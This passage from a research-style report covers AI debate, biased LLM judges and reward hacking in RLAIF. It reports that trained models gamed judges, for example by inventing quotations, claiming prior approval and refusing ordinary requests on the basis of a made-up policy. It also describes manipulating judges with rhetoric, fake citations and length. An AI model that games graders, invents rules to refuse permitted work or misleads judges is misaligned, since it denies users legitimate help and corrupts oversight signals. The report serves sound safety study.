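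The table shows the change in macro-F1 when a critic took part. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
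| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b, judged by gpt-oss-20b | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which is a safer estimate.

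In the three pairings where the critic helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the solution. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. These two judges also did less checking when a critic took part, and tended to summarize the disagreement instead of testing whether the objection was true.

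Five pairings are too few to determine which of these two conditions matters more, because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. The models in all five pairings could check solutions better than they could produce them, so this ability alone was not enough for a critic to help.

Where critics helped, they mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. Macro-F1 would also rise somewhat if a judge that accepted nearly everything just became stricter, but that judge would reject more correct answers too.

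A good objection gave the judge something definite to test, such as an input that makes a program produce the wrong output or a grid that breaks the proposed rule of a puzzle. Such an objection is much stronger evidence of an error than a statement that the solution is "fundamentally flawed", because a specific counterexample is hard to produce when the solution is right.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant benefit from extra turns, according to Qian. In these tasks, therefore, a critic exposes most errors by finding them and stating them once for the judge to check, rather than by exchanging rebuttals.

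These critics were free to agree, and as far as anyone can tell, the proposers were not deliberately defending wrong solutions. The experiment therefore tests whether a critic catches unintentional mistakes, not whether it stops deliberate deception. When the critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions rather than inventing objections to correct ones. A critic that could win only by disagreeing would have an incentive to invent objections, and a judge that relied on it would then reject correct answers.

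### People gained from debate, but most models did not

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues made one side defend a falsehood in every debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The false statement describes exploratory research, as if no such aircraft had ever flown, and the true one describes limits on an existing market.

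Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements. Each spoke three times, in at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterward, which shows how the debate changed their minds. Across several versions of the experiment, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

The table shows results for people and for models that received no instructions about what to believe. The last column gives the share of debates that the false side won, which is the share of verdicts that were wrong after the debate.

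| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | False side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 53% |

People's accuracy improved by 16 points. Among the models, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma became much less accurate, and the other two small open models also got worse, though not significantly.

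The five commercial models judged correctly far more often than people did, both before and after the debate, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from debate and could mainly be misled by it. People knew much less and had more to learn, but the debater defending the falsehood still won more than two in five of the debates they judged.

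The 16-point gain among human judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. Of 92 people, 38 gave correct verdicts at first and 53 did after the debate. Because the group started below 50%, guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy by about 9 points, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger with the addition of people who read the same kind of debate before discussing it in a group, which brings accuracy after the debate to 61.3%. Among judges who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy was 74.0%.

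Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, about as much as debate did. Adding an opponent therefore did not measurably protect this judge from a false argument.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Kenton and colleagues had found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Gemma may be too weak to assess Opus 4.5's arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 in strength to learn much from them. But people are hard to place on the same scale, and Carro and colleagues did not vary the difference in strength directly.

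In another version, the researchers wrote a mistaken general belief into the judge's instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the true statement in only 3.5% of cases before the debate and 20.2% after it, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are weak evidence of how stubborn the models are, because the instructions told them to answer from an assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept giving the false answer may have been following the first instruction.

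### Rhetoric moves human judges even when an opponent replies

Debate might expose a false claim and still reward the side that presents its case better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges had not read the story, and both debaters had to stick to the evidence in it.

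The researchers then rewrote the arguments of one side, using one of four techniques:

- repeating an early impression so that it dominates the rest (anchoring)
- relying on logical fallacies
- adding technical or legal jargon
- making the argument longer, with an extra supporting reason

They applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others, leaving the opposing side's text unchanged. This produced 68 debates, including four without manipulation, and 369 people each judged one debate.

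Manipulation moved verdicts toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant on its own. Padding and jargon may therefore still help debaters win over human judges, even though the language-model judges of 2026 penalize padding.

Typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect than the study found. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried them on six language models and kept a manipulated version only if it swayed at least one model in the intended direction and none in the other. They also left the opponent's text unchanged, whereas a live opponent might have pointed out the fallacy or the jargon.

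Recognizing the manipulation seemed to help. People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it in 48% of cases, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it. Only 88 people, about 30% of those who judged a manipulated debate, correctly identified the manipulated side.

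Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as a large effect of speaking order, but the difference could come from the stories themselves. There were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two. Either way, the accuser of the innocent suspect won about half of these debates without inventing any evidence.

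Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The two groups may have read different stories, so this does not prove that looking at physical evidence made judges more accurate. But it is consistent with the result from code and puzzles, where the judges that did their own checking benefited from the critic.

### Letting judges debate each other

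Judges can also debate each other, discussing the answers before giving a joint verdict. *ChatEval*, a system from 2023, does this by giving several copies of one model different roles, such as critic, psychologist and scientist. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compares how often ChatEval and a single judge contradict their own verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped.

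| Model | Answers | Single judge | After debate among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Clearly different | 12.9% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Similar | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Clearly different | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Similar | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Debate made the verdicts less consistent in three of the four cases. Panels whose members voted independently were slightly more consistent than their best member. A panel of three weaker models, for example, was inconsistent on 11.6% of the clearly different pairs, compared with 13.3% for the best of the three. These rates measure only consistency, so a panel with a low rate could still repeatedly give the wrong verdict.

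Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some of the copies mistaken beliefs. During discussion, 25% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of the minority gave in. Forced consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority were talked out of the right answer.

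Outnumbered judges also gave up a correct answer more often (26%) than a wrong one (18%). In panels of seven judges with different personas, drawn from five different models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. It is unclear whether the different models or the different personas were responsible. Discussion barely changed the accuracy of human judges, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

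If most judges on a uniform panel accept a false claim, their arguments for it during discussion can therefore win over other judges without any new evidence.

### When an opponent removes the advantage

An opponent discourages a bold falsehood only if it lowers the falsehood's chance of winning far enough. In the payoff model's example of an often-fooled judge, that chance must fall from 60% to below 40% before an agent that thinks its claim is probably false (p = 0.2) does better by hedging. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings, critics lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points. That helps someone who wants reliable verdicts, but it might not be enough to change what a competitor does.

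Debate works best against a false claim when the flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, a program may fail on one unusual input that a judge might never think of. Once the critic names that input, the judge can work out the result, so a debater who knowingly defends the faulty program risks losing to a one-sentence objection.

A false claim is much harder to defeat when nobody in the debate can check it. Suppose an agent asserts that a method cut costs by 30% in a trial, and its opponent has no access to the trial's records. The opponent can say that no evidence supports the figure, but an honest debater reporting a real trial would face the same objection. Unless the judge treats missing evidence as a reason to withhold the win, the outcome depends on presentation.

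None of these experiments fairly tests a bluffer against an opponent that knows no more than it does. Carro and colleagues' debaters probably knew which statement was true, Liu and colleagues gave theirs the whole story, and Elasky and colleagues' critics could work through the problem. Yet the incentive to bluff is strongest when both agents are uninformed.

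## What do models learn when they are trained to win a judge's approval?

Models trained on a judge's verdicts often improve at first and then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In a Google DeepMind study, adding a critic kept accuracy from falling only after the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Without a limit, the critic won almost every contest by writing more. Some models trained on scores from judges that reason before scoring still learned to win with useless answers.

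### How a small bias grows during training

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes several answers to the same question and a judge scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. This repeats with new questions, often for hundreds of steps.

A model trained to win a judge's approval learns from the judge's mistakes as much as from its correct verdicts. If the judge overrates a feature such as length, answers with that feature tend to score above average, so the model produces more of them. The effect of even a small bias, which would change only a few verdicts in a single contest, accumulates over training.

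Suppose 1% of a model's answers open with a reassuring phrase that adds nothing. The judge gives those answers 0.55 on average and the others 0.50. In an idealized version of the training, each step changes the odds of the phrase in this way:

New odds = old odds × e^(η × difference in score)

Here η is the size of the training step. If η is 1, the odds of the phrase appearing grow by about 5% per step, so it appears in half of the answers after 92 steps and in 99% after 184. Real training is less regular because many features change at once, but it still favors the phrase in the same way.

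A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) can magnify small differences further. It compares each answer with the others written for the same question:

Advantage = (score − group average) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If eight answers are all correct, but four score 0.52 because of the phrase and four score 0.50, their advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the scores were 0.70 and 0.50. So when the answers don't differ in correctness, the whole training signal comes from the judge's preferences, however slight. Confident wording only broke ties in Datta and Baitalik's contests, but it could spread through a model's answers this way.

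### Training against a judge alone

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this process in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using problems similar to those of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

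The judge voted eight times on each solution without seeing a reference answer, and the reward was the share of votes that called the final answer correct. The researchers used the true answers only for evaluation.

The reward kept rising, while accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. Zhou's self-play experiment had shown a similar gap between acceptance and accuracy in a small model. To track how much the verdicts still revealed about correctness, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

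MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

Reward and MCC can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 70 are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones gives an average reward of 0.75 and has an MCC of 0.63. If it later accepts 69 of the correct answers and 28 of the wrong ones, the average reward rises to 0.97, but the MCC falls to 0.14.

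The model in the DeepMind study learned to use authoritative language, rely on unproven shortcuts and sometimes claim that the problem was flawed. It also added text as if the judge or an opponent had already approved the solution. Such text appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

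In one problem, the judge accepted a wrong answer that the model had reached by a shortcut. During the day, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile, in that order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The model answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 had not yet arrived and would be the first one typed after lunch. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type it later in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. The judge repeated the model's assumption.

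Persuasive habits also transferred to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. A model rewarded by the judge earned almost as much on new problems as on those used in training, but the difference was much larger when the reward was based on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to the question.

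Giving the judge a reference answer may not prevent this. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. The judge compared each prediction with the line a person had written and scored it for similarity in meaning and completeness. The scores rose steadily, but in a blind comparison of 100 examples, human annotators never preferred the trained model's line to the real one. They had preferred the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time.

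The trained model wrote long replies full of needless affirmations and side details. The scoring rule may be part of the cause, because a longer reply is more likely to include everything in the real human reply, and the completeness criterion doesn't penalize extra material. Letting the model reason before it replied raised the judge's scores further but made the model's predictions of real human replies worse.

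### What a critic added

In the debate version of the DeepMind experiment, a second copy of the model read each solution and wrote a critique. The judge then read both. If the solver received a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. Training updated the same model in both roles.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
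|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.747 |
| True answers | 0.773 |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers:

(0.747 − 0.726) ÷ (0.773 − 0.726) ≈ 0.45

The gain of two percentage points is small. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, and the MCC remained stable for much longer. On a task without known answers, developers could not see accuracy begin to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

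The peak figures combine three runs with the judge alone, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

Slower learning may also explain part of the stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes could delay reward hacking even if the critic didn't help. Running the judge-only version at the same slower pace would show how much of the benefit comes from the critic.

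The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, which often convinced the judge, and it complained about ambiguities in the problem, which rarely won a majority of the votes. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did.

The researchers prompted the critic either to confirm correct solutions and put truth before winning, or to present the strongest case against the solution. Training produced the same behavior with both prompts, because only the reward continued to shape the critic. In a separate test, they told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. It learned to ignore that instruction too and solve the problems properly, apparently because correct solutions won more easily.

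Bluffing worked better against a weaker judge. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its explanations to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. The reply was poorly argued, however, and relied on capital letters and accusations against the critic.

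Rebuttals had changed almost no verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' debates between untrained models. They may matter more here because the judge was so weak, or because a critic learns different habits when its criticism will be answered. Adding a rebuttal did not help the normal judge in preliminary runs.

### Without a word limit, the critic won by writing more

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. They believe a trained critic will hack the judge unless the rules restrain it.

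The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with larger penalties the further a critique ran over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the contest.

This is the clearest example of a length preference growing under training, but the researchers do not report how long the critiques became or exactly how often they won. Longer critiques can also contain more objections, so length alone may not explain their advantage. Testing this would require padding short critiques without adding objections.

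What a model learns also depends on the judge's age. In Soumik's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both favored longer answers, so the smaller Flash Lite plausibly does too. Gemini 3.8 Flash penalizes padding, so a critic trained against it might gain nothing from length, though it could still exploit some other weakness.

A short critique is enough when a solution has one decisive flaw. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver claimed a minimum value for an algebraic expression. The critic objected that the expression could never reach this value, because that would require a cubic equation to have three positive roots, and the equation had only one real root. The judge checked the objection and rejected the solution.

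Other flaws take longer to explain. An error may depend on several earlier steps, or matter only in a case that the critic has to construct. A word limit then removes useful evidence along with the padding, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the judge will miss subtle flaws as a result.

Even a critic that can identify the correct answer may struggle to convince a judge of it. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too unlikely to revise its initial assessment.

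Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This reasoning does not apply when people rely on the arguments themselves. For example, someone who used the trained critic to review proposals would receive invented objections along with real ones.

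### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that study, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections, so the judge's verdicts got worse instead of staying informative.

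A solver can improve even when the judge rejects most correct solutions, because training depends on differences in reward between solutions. Suppose a critic argues against solutions so persuasively that the judge accepts only 20% of correct ones and 10% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still score higher on average, so training continues to favor them. If the two acceptance rates become equal, the reward no longer contains information about correctness.

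The two teams explain the spurious objections differently. Kenton's team points to the task. Wells's team used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the problems in their study and judge most solutions to them. Kenton's team thinks this led Wells's team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model had more to learn, both as a solver and as a critic.

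Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the contest. Their critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge to reject a solution, and it spoke last. The critic in the main DeepMind experiment had the same two advantages and also dominated until the researchers limited its words. This suggests the rules explain at least part of the problem, though the studies differ in too many ways to say how much. A direct test would train the Qwen model on harder problems with the DeepMind word limits.

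### Do more rounds of debate help?

Training is expensive, so Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated it with best-of-n selection. They generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Then they calculated which solutions would win if each side could draw several attempts and keep the one that did best with the judge.

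Rank N solutions by their score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. If n draws are made at random and the same solution can come up twice, the solution with rank k wins with probability:

P(k) = (k ÷ N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

If a judge picks the best of n answers drawn at random, with replacement, from 50 solutions, its favorite is chosen 2% of the time when n is 1 and 18% when n is 10. Increasing n therefore shifts the output toward whatever the judge rewards, much as training does.

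The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the extra rounds raised it further. On formal mathematical proofs, a critic raised accuracy but a rebuttal lowered it.

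More rounds also mean more text, so the researchers let solvers without a critic think longer. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

Selecting the most effective critiques barely changed accuracy compared with using ordinary ones. Arcadia Alignment concludes that a fixed critic was enough on most of its questions. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after preliminary training runs in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

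Both results can be right. Best-of-n selection treats each question separately, so it cannot find and reinforce a habit that works on all of them. Long training can do this, as it did for the solver in the DeepMind study when it trained against the judge alone. The same kind of habit might eventually work against a fixed critic too. But the selection study's main analysis covers only 28 questions, and its judge had to answer with a single token, so it is weak evidence either way about training.

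### A protocol that the models failed to learn

Debate can also fail because the models never learn to play it well. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol to stop a debater from hiding a flaw in an argument that is too complicated to check:

1. A prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. An estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
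3. The prover picks the claim whose probability looks most mistaken, and breaks that one down in turn.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted checker decides whether it is true.

The prover gains when the estimator's probabilities are wrong. In theory, this makes honest play the best strategy under two conditions. The estimator must be well calibrated and, as the summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* explains, arguments must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

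In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and penalized the estimator by the Brier score. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover often broke a claim into statements that had little to do with it, and its average reward stayed near or below zero.

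The results mostly show agents that did not learn, although the abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The prover's behavior hardly changed from the original model's, so it can't have developed much of a strategy, honest or dishonest. In the main setup, it received only one update every five rounds, or at most 20 in 100 rounds.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and say the failure does not refute the protocol. They also list small models, limited computing power and unreliable rewards among the likely causes. The experiment suggests that good incentives do not help if the models cannot learn from them, but it provides little evidence about whether a capable prover would find a way to cheat.

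### Do judges that reason resist better?

Another option is to improve the judge instead of adding an opponent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that output a score directly. The tasks were general requests with no single correct answer, so the paper used the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard.

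The researchers had gpt-oss-120b score thousands of answers from 0 to 9, then trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. They used each small judge to train other models, which gpt-oss-120b then scored. The table shows how closely several small judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last column describes how gpt-oss-120b scored the models trained with each judge.

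| Small judge | Agreement | Scores from gpt-oss-120b during training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising to a high level |

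Models trained on any of the judges eventually received almost the highest possible reward from that judge. Using a larger judge without reasoning only delayed the drop in the scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers also poorly predicted those scores. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, but training on it led to much lower scores from gpt-oss-120b.

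The reasoning judges looked successful until the researchers read the answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and then say that its refusal was correct. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it answered that a policy prohibited such essays. The larger judge treated the policy as real and was inclined to give the refusal the top score. The researchers found the same strategy in every one of the more than 100 examples they inspected. Rewording the judge's instructions to target this strategy did not help.

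The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline's. The Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On hard technical prompts it scored only 39.1%. A version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge used a related strategy. It made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. That version scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3.

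One explanation is that the small judges learned the larger judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A model that learned to deceive the small judge would then often deceive the larger one too. The results fit this explanation, because scores from gpt-oss-120b stayed high only when the small judge had learned from that model's reasoning, and more reasoning generally raised the scores. But Liu and colleagues did not have people rate the answers, so the experiment cannot show which judge produced the most useful model.

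A second, stronger judge would not have exposed the problem, since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both rated the trained model's results favorably. Both judges come from OpenAI, and one from another company might have been more likely to detect it.

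## Which remedies reduce the reward for unsupported claims?

Developers can change the judge's instructions, the way they combine its verdicts, the evidence it can consult, or what a competitor loses by being wrong. Warnings and web searches helped judges in tests on fixed answers. Competitors that learn from the verdicts are harder to stop from making unsupported claims. A reward that penalizes misplaced confidence has worked on a model in training, but the researchers in that case knew the true answers.

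### Warning the judge or asking it to review its verdict

Yin and colleagues tried two ways of correcting a judge without training it. The first was to add a warning to the prompt, naming a bias and instructing the judge to ignore the cue that triggers it. For authority bias, the warning was that fake citations and academic jargon do not make an answer more correct. The second was self-review, in which the judge gave a verdict, analyzed whether the bias had influenced it, and decided again. They also tested RBD-8B, a small model that other researchers had trained to detect biased verdicts. The judge read RBD-8B's analysis and reconsidered its verdict.

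The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer when the wrong one cited invented research.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-review | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

Claude made 106 errors in 500 pairs with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, while self-review corrected only 28. The warning produced a net gain of 59 pairs, so it also introduced about three new errors.

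Self-review often failed because it focused on the judge's motive. In the example about Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism, the review identified the paper as fraudulent but found no bias, on the grounds that the judge had probably picked the answer for its relevance and not its authority. The wrong verdict therefore stood. Under the review prompt, ambiguous cases also counted as unbiased. Checking whether the chosen answer was true might have caught this error.

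When the researchers told Claude that another model had made the first judgment, the results changed by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a bias toward Claude's own judgments does not explain the failure.

Self-review was more dependable than the warning across the seven biases in the study. It improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias; the exception was a small drop in gpt-oss's consistency when the answers swapped places. The warning improved 13 combinations and made seven slightly worse, although Yin and colleagues call its gains consistent. It had no effect on Gemma's preference for long answers, while self-review raised Gemma's accuracy on the test for that bias from 76.4% to 91.6%.

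A developer may not know which bias a competitor will exploit. On the citation test, Claude's accuracy was 84.4% when the review listed all seven biases without saying which one applied, the same as when it named the right one. Accuracy was 80.8% when the review referred only to "any systematic bias".

The trained detector learned from examples of four biases: position, length, claimed majorities and emotional tone. On the three biases missing from those examples, it made the judges worse in five of nine cases, but only by 1.0 to 2.6 points, and it helped all three judges with invented citations. It hurt the judges more on position bias, which was in its training examples. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%, and the other two judges also became less consistent.

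In the citation test, only the wrong answer has a citation. A judge that rejected every cited answer would score 100%, so the gains don't show whether the warning made judges check claims or merely distrust citations. The judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested already reject many good answers because of an appended citation. Warning them about authority could make them penalize an honest answer that cites a real source.

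### Combining several verdicts

Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight other strategies. The most successful one tells the judge to score both answers on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and to reason step by step. The judge does this once with the answers in each order, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

The table compares the plain prompt with this combined strategy. The first results column shows agreement with human votes on 400 pairs. The second shows accuracy on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The third shows the preference for longer answers, on the same −1 to +1 scale as before.

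| Judge | Agreement with people | Accuracy on LLMBar | Preference for longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |

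Soumik made 20 such comparisons of agreement with people. Even if no strategy had any effect, about one of the 20 would look significant by chance, so he corrected for multiple comparisons. The gains of 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash remained significant after the correction, but Llama's gain of 4.5 did not. A third gain, of 7.3 points for Claude from step-by-step reasoning alone, remained significant in his regression but not in a simpler paired test.

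Gemini 2.5 Flash may have gained mainly by declaring more ties. The human voters called 97 of the 400 pairs a tie. Flash declared 17 ties with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined strategy, while its agreement with the voters rose by only 30 pairs. Matching more of the human ties could explain that whole gain, even if Flash got no better at telling a sound answer from an unsupported one. More ties can't explain Claude's gain, because its ties fell from 98 to 50.

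Ties also help to explain the losses in accuracy on LLMBar, where every pair has a better answer and a tie always counts as a mistake. But a tie also keeps the misleading answer from winning, which may be what a developer wants, and overall accuracy does not show how often that answer won outright. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap was safer, raising Claude's accuracy on LLMBar to 87.0% without lowering any other judge's.

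The combined strategy made four of the five judges more favorable to longer answers, including the two with the clearest gains in agreement with human votes. A judge can therefore become better at predicting human votes while becoming easier to sway with length. None of Soumik's strategies reduced the preference for length across all the judges. Length-controlled win rates can correct for this preference in a ranking, but not in a single verdict.

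### Letting the judge search or decline to decide

A judge that lacks knowledge of a subject needs outside evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a judge search the web when it is uncertain. The judge receives one short factual answer at a time, without a reference answer, and decides whether it is true.

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. Its uncertainty comes from the probabilities it assigns to "True" and "False", and is highest when both are 50%.
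2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
3. Otherwise the system searches for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt, and the judge decides again.
4. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the new verdict stands. If not, the judge abstains and the case goes to a person.

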